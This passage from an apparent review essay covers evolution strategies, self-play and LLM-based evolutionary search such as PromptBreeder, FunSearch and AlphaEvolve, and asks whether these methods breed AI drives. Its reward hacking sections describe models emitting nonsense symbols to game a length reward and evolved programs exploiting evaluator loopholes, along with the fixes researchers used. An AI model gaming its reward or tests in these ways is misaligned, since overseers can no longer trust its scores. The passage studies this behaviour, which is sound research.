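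When one model plays both sides, the winner and the loser share the same weights, so there is no selection between agents. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) similarly uses one model as both a challenger that writes instructions and a solver that answers them. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MARSHAL*, extend self-play to cooperative as well as competitive games.

*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that language models in self-play can also go in circles, cycling between kinds of question from one iteration to the next, because the training enforces variety only within the current batch. Scores may rise early and then collapse. *SPADE* (2026) mentions a similar system, R-Zero, whose two separately trained copies of a model stop improving after a few iterations.

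One remedy borrows directly from fictitious play. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), a language model receives a summary of its opponent's average past strategy and writes a new strategy to beat it. Because the strategies are text, the system can keep a record of earlier opponents without storing hundreds of frozen networks. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model evolves small programs that fight each other in the game Core War, where the objective keeps changing as the programs adapt.

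Unlike most of these systems, PopuLoRA, the population of problem-setting teachers and problem-solving students, combines league matchmaking with the replacement of losers. Its population therefore undergoes selection, which the *Nature* league does not. Creus Castanyer and colleagues adapted AlphaStar's method of choosing opponents so that most pairings match a teacher with a student of similar strength. The lead then alternated between teachers and students throughout training.

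Exploiters have also appeared in games where the players could share. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model was trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its own reward in a game called Trust-and-Split. Its opponent was a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to exploit its opponent, and its reward rose as the opponent's fell. The researchers then repeated the training against an agent that cooperates with cooperative partners and retaliates against others. The learner had the same objective but could not gain by exploiting this agent, and it learned to cooperate.

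## Evolution strategies as gradient estimation

An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a neural network, scores them and uses the scores to improve the original. Like AlphaStar's main exploiters, the copies compete but leave no successors. Users of the method call the copies a population, the alterations mutations and the scores fitness, but the version that AI researchers mostly use today is closer to gradient descent than to natural selection.

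### The update and where it comes from

Evolution strategies date from the 1960s. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied a simple version to modern neural networks at OpenAI. Let θ be the network's parameters and F(θ) its score, such as the points it earns in a game. Each round has three steps:

1. The program draws n random perturbations, ε₁ to εₙ. Each contains one number per parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
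2. It scores n copies of the network, giving Fᵢ = F(θ + σεᵢ). The constant σ sets how far the copies lie from the original.
3. It adds α × (1/nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + … + Fₙεₙ) to θ, where α is the learning rate.

This raises the average score of the copies, J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]. To see why, take a network with one parameter and write x = θ + σε for a copy's value. The average is then

J(θ) = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx

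where p is a bell curve centred on θ with standard deviation σ. When θ moves, F(x) stays the same at every x and only the bell curve shifts. The rate at which p(x) changes as its centre moves is p(x) × (x − θ)/σ², which equals p(x) × ε/σ. So

gradient of J = ∫ F(x) p(x) (ε/σ) dx = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

The formula doesn't use the slope of F, so the method works even when the score changes in jumps or comes from a program that can't be differentiated.

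Suppose F(θ) = −θ², which is highest at θ = 0. The search starts at θ = 1 with σ = 0.1 and uses the two perturbations +1 and −1.

| ε | Copy's parameter | Score | Score × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | −1.21 | −1.21 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.81 | 0.81 |

The last column averages −0.2, and dividing by σ gives a gradient estimate of −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves from 1 to 0.8. The true gradient of −θ² is −2θ, which is also −2 at θ = 1. The estimate is exact here because the function is quadratic and the perturbations come in an opposite pair. With millions of parameters, the estimate is noisy and improves as the number of copies grows.

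The method's main advantage was speed. If the computers know one another's random seeds, each can reconstruct the perturbations the others used, so each has to send only its score. Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. They also tested the method on 51 Atari games. After an hour of training, it beat the published results of A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, on 23 games and fell short on 28. To match A3C on most of the games, it needed 3 to 10 times as much game data.

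### One parent and no lineages

In the example, the program discarded both copies and moved the original to 0.8, a value that neither copy had, rather than adopting the better copy's value of 0.9. The worse copy also affected the result, because its low score pushed θ away from that copy's value. A copy in an evolution strategy can therefore make a negative contribution to the next generation, whereas an organism can do no worse than leave no offspring.

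Lewontin's heredity condition fails too. Every copy in a round has the same parent, so no copy can resemble its own parent more than it resembles another copy's parent. A useful mutation survives only as a small part of an average, instead of spreading from one copy to its descendants, and no line of networks lasts long enough to compete with another.

Within one round, however, the arithmetic is that of selection. Adding 2.01 to both scores in the example gives 0.80 and 1.20, and leaves the estimate unchanged because the two perturbations cancel. If these new scores are treated as numbers of offspring, the covariance of offspring number with the parameter is (0.80 × 1.1 + 1.20 × 0.9)/2 − 1 × 1 = −0.02. Dividing by σ² = 0.01 gives −2 again. The update is therefore proportional to the selection term of the Price equation for an imaginary generation. The program estimates the direction in which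 selection would shift the parameters, moves a single network in that direction and starts again with fresh copies.

### A genetic algorithm with the same mutations

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used mutations of the same form, θ + σε, in a genetic algorithm. Each generation had about 1,000 networks, and the algorithm kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones as parents. It made each new network by mutating a randomly chosen parent, and it also carried over the best network unchanged. It did no averaging and did not estimate a gradient. In the one-parameter example, this algorithm would keep 0.9 as a parent, discard 1.1 and make no further use of its score.

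Such and colleagues stored each network as the random seed of its first ancestor followed by the seed of every mutation since. This record of its lineage took up a few thousand bytes, even for a network with more than four million parameters.

Across 13 Atari games, A3C had the best score on four, while the genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy and DQN, another reinforcement learning method, had the best score on three each. Random search did surprisingly well, beating A3C on six games and DQN and the evolution strategy on three each. Evidently, a lucky set of parameters can score well on some of these games. On Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score within one generation, before inheritance could have had much effect.

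Like population-based training, the genetic algorithm meets all of Lewontin's conditions and is clearly breeder selection. People chose the score, and each network played alone, so none could gain by setting back a rival. In another version, Such and colleagues ignored reward and copied the networks whose behaviour differed most from anything seen before. This version solved a maze in which the methods that optimised reward got stuck, so changing only the test changed what the algorithm bred.

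In *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, Lorenc and Neruda (2025) contrast the explicit population of a genetic algorithm with the implicit population of an evolution strategy. The genetic algorithm keeps a set of individuals, while the evolution strategy keeps only the mean of a normal distribution and samples individuals from it as needed.

### A preference for forgiving parameters

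Because an evolution strategy averages scores over perturbed copies of a network, it can favor parameters that score lower but tolerate perturbation better. Suppose one setting of the parameters scores 10, but only one in ten of its perturbed copies scores 10 and the rest score 0. Another setting scores 3, and so do all its copies. The averages are 1 and 3, so an evolution strategy ranks the second setting higher, although a method that scores only the unperturbed network would rank the first higher.

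Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed this with simple two-parameter landscapes in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. They compared the evolution strategy with finite differences, which estimates a slope by making tiny changes to each parameter. One landscape was a hill with a hole at the top, where the score dropped to zero. With σ = 0.16, the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole, where the central network scored zero but its copies landed on the high ground around it. With σ = 0.04, it moved away so that its copies mostly missed the hole. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge, much as finite differences did.

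In another landscape, the score rose along a ridge that steadily narrowed. Finite differences followed the ridge to the end, but the evolution strategy, with σ = 0.12, stopped early because going further would have put too many of its copies off the ridge. Large perturbations helped in a third landscape, which had a gap with no score and no slope. With σ = 0.18, some copies landed on the far side, and the centre moved across. When there was no score beyond the gap, the evolution strategy stayed where it was.

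Lehman and colleagues then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to control a simulated humanoid. They compared networks trained with an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The networks walked about equally well, but when their weights were randomly changed, those from the evolution strategy lost much less performance than the others. Since the genetic algorithm uses the same kind of mutation, the evolution strategy's averaging seems to be responsible. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the genetic algorithm needed much smaller mutations to work and so put less pressure on its networks to tolerate large ones.

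*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) appears to contradict this, but both results can be right. The paper compares the evolution strategy with a version that first subtracts the original network's score from each copy's score, as finite differences does. It proves that the difference between the two estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of copies. However, the proof uses perturbations of the same size for both methods, while Lehman and colleagues' argument concerns perturbations too large to measure the slope at a single point.

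Lehman and colleagues note that ordinary evolutionary algorithms also tend to favour solutions that are robust to mutation, if the mutation rate is high and the best individual is not carried over unchanged. In those algorithms this robustness is a by-product of selection, whereas an evolution strategy optimises for it directly.

A network's robustness to random weight changes could matter modestly for safety. If a habit survives small changes to the weights, later training might have more difficulty removing it, whether it is good or bad. This robustness is not a drive to survive, because the network does nothing to protect itself, and it needn't show in the network's behaviour at all.

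### Mutation that behaves like a gradient

Selection among random mutations can approximate gradient descent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses training in which a network's weights mutate at random and each mutation's effect on the loss influences whether it is kept. In the limit of small mutations, this is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. Averaging over many independent runs cancels the noise, leaving ordinary gradient descent. Simulations showed the same correspondence for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

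An invented rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is θ², which has a slope of 2 at θ = 1, and each mutation adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability. A step up raises the loss by about 0.2, and a step down lowers it by about the same amount. The program keeps a mutation with probability 0.5 minus the change in the loss, so it keeps about 30% of steps up and 70% of steps down. The average movement is then about (0.1 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7)/2 = −0.02. If the slope were half as steep, the program would keep about 40% of steps up and 60% of steps down, and the average movement would be about −0.01. On average, θ moves downhill in proportion to the slope, even though the program never calculates the slope.

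When an evolution strategy adds noise of standard deviation σ to each of d parameters, each copy lands a distance of about σ√d from the original, so the copies stay near it only if σ shrinks as d grows. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, proved that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, the update approaches the ordinary gradient for a broad class of scores, including some that have jumps. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can diverge. The theorem describes the limit as d grows, so it does not show how closely any particular training run follows the gradient.

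These results weaken the anthropomorphism objection in one respect. If mutation and filtering on a fixed loss produce, on average, the same result as gradient descent on that loss, then the absence of evolution is not a safeguard by itself. The results also do not support the view that evolution itself adds something sinister, because the loss accounts for the outcome in this setting. The correspondence does not obviously extend to populations whose members change one another's scores, since they have no fixed loss to descend.

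### Evolution strategies for language models

Until 2025, researchers had mostly used these methods on networks with no more than a few million parameters. Lorenc and Neruda's largest network had about 2.5 million and needed 300 processor cores at a time. Searching at random among the billions of parameters of a language model seemed hopeless.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the parameters of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and found that 30 copies per round were enough. They trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared the method with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable.

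| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the same evolution strategy with a different implementation of GRPO and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by three or four percentage points. On Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the evolution strategy scored 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%, whereas Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% and 14.8%. The two papers differ most on GRPO's score, so a weak baseline probably explains much of the margin Qiu and colleagues found. The evolution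 strategy still came surprisingly close to GRPO, the standard method.

Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. Most of a language model's parameters are in large grids of numbers. Perturbing every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid takes 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL can instead multiply a random column by a random row, which takes 8,192. This greatly restricts each perturbation, but not the sum of perturbations over a large population. A 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model trained with EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown, against 23% with GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. A 14-billion-parameter version rose from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. On more conventional Qwen models, EGGROLL and GRPO did about equally well.

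The same team also trained a small language model from scratch, storing its weights as whole numbers and using up to 1,048,576 copies per round. All the copies in a round came from one parent, and none became a parent itself. The model predicted text somewhat better than one of similar dimensions trained by gradient descent, but used about 180 times as much computation.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, showed that EGGROLL's restricted perturbations recover the gradient exactly for quadratic functions such as the −θ² above. They also found a way to score each perturbation once, without also scoring its opposite. In fourteen tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, this method did significantly better than EGGROLL in eleven and significantly worse in none.

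### Reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. The reward measured only length, so nonsense could earn as much as a good answer. Training with GRPO sometimes led the model to produce short runs of meaningless symbols, unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. The evolution strategy never led to this behavior in their runs, although it had no such penalty and earned a similar reward.

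Their explanation is that an evolution strategy needs a whole neighbourhood of networks to score well, and a trick that depends on precise parameters will fail in most of the copies. They also suggest that GRPO finds such tricks more easily because it adds randomness at every word, whereas each copy in the evolution strategy answers without randomness.

This explanation is plausible but thinly supported, since the evidence comes from one task and one model, with four runs per setting. It also applies only to cheating that stops working after small changes to the weights. If the cheating still works after such changes, it raises the average score across nearby weights, so an evolution strategy should reinforce it.

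### Forgetting as random drift

Abdi and colleagues found that the evolution strategy harmed the model's existing abilities. As it trained a Qwen model on Countdown, the model's accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell about 10% from its peak, and kept falling after Countdown performance levelled off. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 rounds, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

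Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, attributed the movement to a random walk. Most directions in parameter space barely affect the score. Perturbations in those directions should average out, but with only 30 copies they don't cancel completely, and the remainder accumulates over the rounds. After T rounds with N copies and d parameters, the squared distance from the start should be about α²dT/N.

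Hoy and colleagues used a model with about 4 billion parameters, a learning rate of 0.00075, 30 copies and 100 rounds per task. For these settings, the formula predicts a distance of about 87 after one task and 173 after four. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, compared with only 1.00 and 1.84 for GRPO. Nearly all of the evolution strategy's movement was therefore noise. This is similar to genetic drift in biology, where traits with no effect on fitness change at random, unguided by selection, and change faster in small populations.

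The noise did limited harm. In single-task training, 300 rounds of the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. When the model learned the four tasks in sequence, with 100 rounds per task, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Networks on the straight line between the two methods' final weights also worked well, as one would expect if both methods had found much the same improvement and one had also drifted a lot.

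Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, argue that this movement need not cause forgetting. Their models moved more than 40 times as far as under GRPO, yet mostly kept their abilities on tasks outside the training data. Resetting the smaller changes, which made up most of the total, hardly affected performance on the trained task. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' earlier result to overfitting, since that study trained on just 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so the size of the training set could explain part of the decline they found too.

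Ba and colleagues also found a difference in the range of answers. GRPO was better when a model had one attempt at each problem, and the evolution strategy was slightly better when the model had 16 or 32. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also uses evolution strategies to increase the number of problems a model can solve in repeated attempts.

### Whether the name gives a reason to expect drives

An evolution strategy doesn't reward a copy for lasting, because the program deletes every copy after scoring it, whatever the score. Training would favor a tendency to resist deletion only if it raised the score. Copies normally run separately, so they can't take anything from one another. Zador and LeCun's premise that AI never went through natural selection is still true of a language model trained this way, even if its makers describe it as evolved.

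Evolution strategies can still produce acquisitive behaviour because, like population-based training, they score whole episodes, so early stockpiling can increase the total reward. In Krueger and colleagues' game against one's past self, an evolution strategy that maximised total reward over a long episode would teach the learner to cooperate, even without surviving lineages. Reinforcement learning with a long horizon would do the same.

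The designers' choice of what to score matters more than the training method. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a trading agent directly on profit, and such an agent should learn to make money under any method that works. To produce something like an evolved drive, the designers would have to keep several trained agents and copy the ones that did best against the others, which EGGROLL does not do.

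## Evolutionary search by language models, from PromptBreeder to AlphaEvolve

Small random changes work on a neural network's parameters because they usually change its output only a little, but replacing a random character in a working program often stops it from running. Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, has long dealt with this by limiting mutation to a list of permitted changes, such as swapping one arithmetic operation for another. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, point out that drawing up a good list is difficult and takes knowledge of the particular problem.

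A language model can replace the list. Because it has trained on a great deal of human code, its attempt to improve a working function will usually run and may contain a sensible idea. The rest of the evolutionary loop can stay the same. In the Price equation, random mutation of code makes the transmission term strongly negative, because most offspring are worse than their parents. Informed changes make this term less negative, so selection has less loss to offset.

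### PromptBreeder

PromptBreeder evolves prompts, the written instructions that a language model receives along with a question (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Promptbreeder*, 2023). Its population had 50 units. Each unit held two task-prompts, which the model applied in turn to answer a question, and a mutation-prompt, an instruction for rewriting a task-prompt. One of the simplest mutation-prompts was "Make a variant of the prompt."

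The loop is a binary tournament, one of the copying rules used in population-based training:

1. The program picks two units at random.
2. It scores their task-prompts on 100 randomly drawn training questions.
3. It overwrites the lower-scoring unit with a copy of the higher-scoring one.
4. It changes the copy using one of nine operators, also picked at random.

The two basic operators are

new task-prompt = model(mutation-prompt + old task-prompt)

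new mutation-prompt = model(fixed instruction + old mutation-prompt)

Another operator has the model write a new prompt from the task description alone, so the prompt inherits nothing from its parent. A "Lamarckian" operator shows the model a correct worked answer and asks what instruction could have led to it. Others show the model a list of prompts from the population and ask it to continue the list. In one of these, the prompts run from worst to best, but the model is told they run from best to worst, because otherwise it tended to produce near-copies of the last entry.

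PromptBreeder does not score mutation-prompts directly. They spread when the task-prompts they helped to produce score well, because both belong to the same unit. Fernando and colleagues compare this to the way population-based training selects learning rates. When they removed the operators that let the system change how it mutates prompts, results got worse in nearly every test.

A PromptBreeder run typically lasted 20 to 30 generations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2-L model reached 83.9% accuracy with the best evolved prompt, which was essentially the word "SOLUTION". A leading hand-designed method reached 60.5% with the same model. Another automatic method had reached 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". On a test of recognising hate speech, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a simple hand-written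 one.

### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes and colleagues built FunSearch, which evolves a short function inside a fixed program. Its best-known application is the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points that can be chosen from an n-dimensional grid, where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, without any three lying on a line. Lines that wrap around the edges count. In two dimensions the maximum is four of the nine points, but mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions.

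The fixed part of the program goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. FunSearch evolves the function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that treats every point alike. The functions live on "islands", groups that evolve separately, and each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks an island at random and draws two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
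2. It shows them to a language model in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, and asks for version 2.
3. An evaluator runs the new function and discards it if it gives an invalid result or exceeds its limits on time or memory.
4. The program stores any valid function on its parents' island, along with its score.

To choose parents, the program first groups functions that have identical scores on every test input. It then picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's overall score and T is the temperature. If three groups score 10, 11 and 12, their chances are about 9%, 24% and 67% at a temperature of 1, and about 2%, 12% and 87% at 0.5. The temperature falls as an island gains functions and periodically jumps back up, so selection gradually becomes stricter and then loosens again.

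Selection also acts on the islands. Every four hours, the program empties the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest, and restarts each with the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island. This ends searches that are stuck and gives promising ones more time.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 runs produced one that large. In a related search, the researchers noticed a symmetry in an evolved function and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with each added dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years, but the new bound was still far below the upper bound of 2.756.

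FunSearch also improved on standard rules for bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and must go into as few containers as possible. The usual "best fit" rule puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. Suppose two bins have 4 and 7 units of space left and an item of size 3 arrives. Best fit picks the first bin and leaves a gap of 1, which may never be filled. The evolved rules used the fullest bin only when the fit was very tight, and otherwise left a more useful gap elsewhere. On one set of simulated data, the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum was:

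| Items | First bin with room | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

These results took around a million samples from a fairly small, fast model, and the exact choice of model made little difference. The researchers describe the model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", so the method depends heavily on selection.

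### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended FunSearch from functions of 10 to 20 lines to whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with several other programs as inspiration.
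2. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, adding any background material from the user.
3. A language model replies with edits, each of which gives a passage of the parent and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the child through tests of increasing difficulty, stopping early if it does badly.
5. It stores promising children in the database with their scores.

AlphaEvolve used two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, a fast one to produce many candidates and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. Its database combines islands with MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates by type and keeps the best of each. Program length and code complexity can define the types, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). A long program then competes mainly with other long ones, and an unusual approach can survive while it is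 still mediocre. Like PromptBreeder, AlphaEvolve also evolves some of the instructions given to the model, which it keeps in a separate database.

To test whether inheritance mattered, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the original program every time instead of an evolved parent. Progress was clearly worse on both problems they tested. On one of them, they also tried using only a small model, which made progress worse as well.

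AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. Computers perform matrix multiplication constantly. The school method takes 64 multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 49. Some earlier methods used fewer than 49, but they could not be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Applying AlphaEvolve's method at five levels multiplies 1,024 by 1,024 matrices with about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

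| Grids multiplied | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

In all, the system improved the record for 14 sizes. It evolved a search procedure for finding multiplication methods, not the methods themselves, and the changes to that procedure took 15 successive mutations.

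### Savings at Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. One evolved rule helps decide which machine in a data centre should run a new job. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m the fraction of its free memory. The machine's priority is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. A job that needs half of the processor capacity and half of the memory gives a priority of −3. If it needs 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory, the priority is −5.25. The rule therefore avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors are idle. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* announced the system in May 2025.

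Another evolved rule sped up a central operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the whole training by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it slightly sped up the training of the models that would succeed its own. This feedback loop affects how long training takes, not the goals the models learn.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them, improved on several and fell short on some. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average.

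Most of the evolved programs searched for a mathematical object. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to the language model could start a search through millions of candidates. Programs that made big, rough improvements tended to do well early in a run, and those that made fine adjustments tended to do well later.

In a second mode, a program had to give a construction for every size of a problem, not just one. This mode produced new constructions of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite grids of three, four and five dimensions. For a three-dimensional construction, Google's Deep Think system wrote a proof and its AlphaProof system turned it into a form a computer could check.

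The choice of language model mattered more for some problems than others. For one inequality, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but could beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model did not find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that combined cheap and expensive ones, possibly because the weaker models added variety.

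Human advice also mattered a great deal, so some of the variation in these experiments came from what mathematicians already knew. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane of q² points. In such a set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets left out a number of points proportional to q log q. When the researchers mentioned that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, AlphaEvolve immediately found constructions of that order.

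### Loose evaluators and their repair

Selection favours programs that score higher, even if they do so by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which evolved programs exploited loopholes instead of solving the problem. Some evaluators checked a condition only at separate points, even though it had to hold everywhere. Others relied on cheap language models whose judgements were unreliable.

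For example, suppose a curve must never fall below zero, but the evaluator checks it only at intervals of 0.1, starting from 0. A curve that dips below zero at 0.05 can pass, and if the dip improves the score, the search may generate new programs from the one that produced it. Checking more points leaves less room for such errors, and a proof that the curve never falls below zero between the points rules them out.

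Numerical error was a danger in the matrix multiplication work, because a set of decimals can reproduce the right product almost perfectly even when no exact method with so few multiplications has values close to them. The evaluator therefore rounded every number to the nearest whole or half before testing the set, and the model was prompted to write programs that produced such numbers.

Novikov and colleagues took different precautions with Google's systems. They tested the scheduling rule on recent workloads that had not been used to evolve it. The rule could only rank machines that other software had already found suitable, so even a bad rule could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for Gemini-type models, the evaluator compared each version's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final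 version was correct for every possible input.

Some evaluators reward the wrong thing even though they have no loophole. Georgiev and colleagues found that searches could drift towards trivial solutions, and that a smoothly changing score sometimes guided evolution better than a simple count. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

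### Evolving the algorithms that train agents

A test can also be accurate but too narrow. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve two methods of finding good strategies for games with hidden information, such as poker. They scored each candidate on four small games by its exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

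Counterfactual regret minimisation learns a strategy by repeatedly playing a game against itself. After each round, it calculates a regret for every action, which is how much better that action would have done than the strategy it played. The standard rule adds up each action's regrets across rounds and then picks actions in proportion to their positive totals. If three actions have total regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it plays them 75%, 25% and 0% of the time. The final strategy is an average of the strategies from all the rounds. AlphaEvolve could rewrite how regrets are added up, how they are turned into a strategy and how the strategies are averaged.

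The evolved algorithm ranked in the top three on all 18 games in the full evaluation and first on 15. Its most valuable feature was leaving the first 500 of 1,000 rounds out of the average, which kept early mistakes from affecting the answer. Without this delay, exploitability on the test games was typically about 100 times higher.

Other features were mostly fitted to the four training games. Removing one that tracked how much the regrets fluctuated made exploitability about seven times higher on those games, but only about 7% higher on the others. Li and colleagues then reduced the algorithm to three core ideas. This simplified version did much worse than the evolved one on the training games but somewhat better on the test games. Selection had added complexity that helped candidates score well on the games used to select them.

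The other method keeps a population of strategies and repeatedly trains a new one against a mixture of the old ones, like a simple version of AlphaStar's league. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the mixture. Selection among programs thus determined what other agents trained against, although people still decided what counted as a good training setup.

### Newer versions and direct solutions

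Open-source counterparts to AlphaEvolve soon followed, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025). CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and it beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine when all three had the same budget.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Google was regularly using the system to design its AI chips. AlphaEvolve had also cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% and helped a neural network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. Google offered the system to selected business customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

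General-purpose models have begun to solve major open problems in mathematics, often without an evolving population or a score to optimize. Georgiev and colleagues judged AlphaEvolve best at finding combinations of standard ideas and probably the wrong tool for problems that needed deep new insight. That was a fair assessment of evolutionary search for constructions, but language models that write proofs have gone well beyond those limits. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes using teams of agents and computer-checked proofs to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research. Shirobokov also helped create AlphaEvolve.

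Selection has played a smaller role in later systems. FunSearch used around a million samples from a small model, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands from stronger ones. A model that solves a problem on the first attempt needs no selection among candidates. Evolutionary search remains useful for tasks such as chip design and scheduling, where a computer can measure each improvement but nobody expects a final answer.

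### What this kind of selection could breed

PromptBreeder, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve all meet Lewontin's conditions, which makes them clearer cases of selection than AlphaStar's league. Each population consists of varying texts, and offspring inherit most of their text from their parents. The language model that writes the changes keeps the same weights throughout a run, so selection does not act on it. People write the evaluator and control the copying, which makes this breeder selection.

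Candidate programs normally run separately and gain nothing by harming one another. They can affect the test slightly when each program must improve on the best object found so far, because one program's success makes the task harder for the next. Exploiting a loophole matters more than this effect and, like cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' game, takes no planning.

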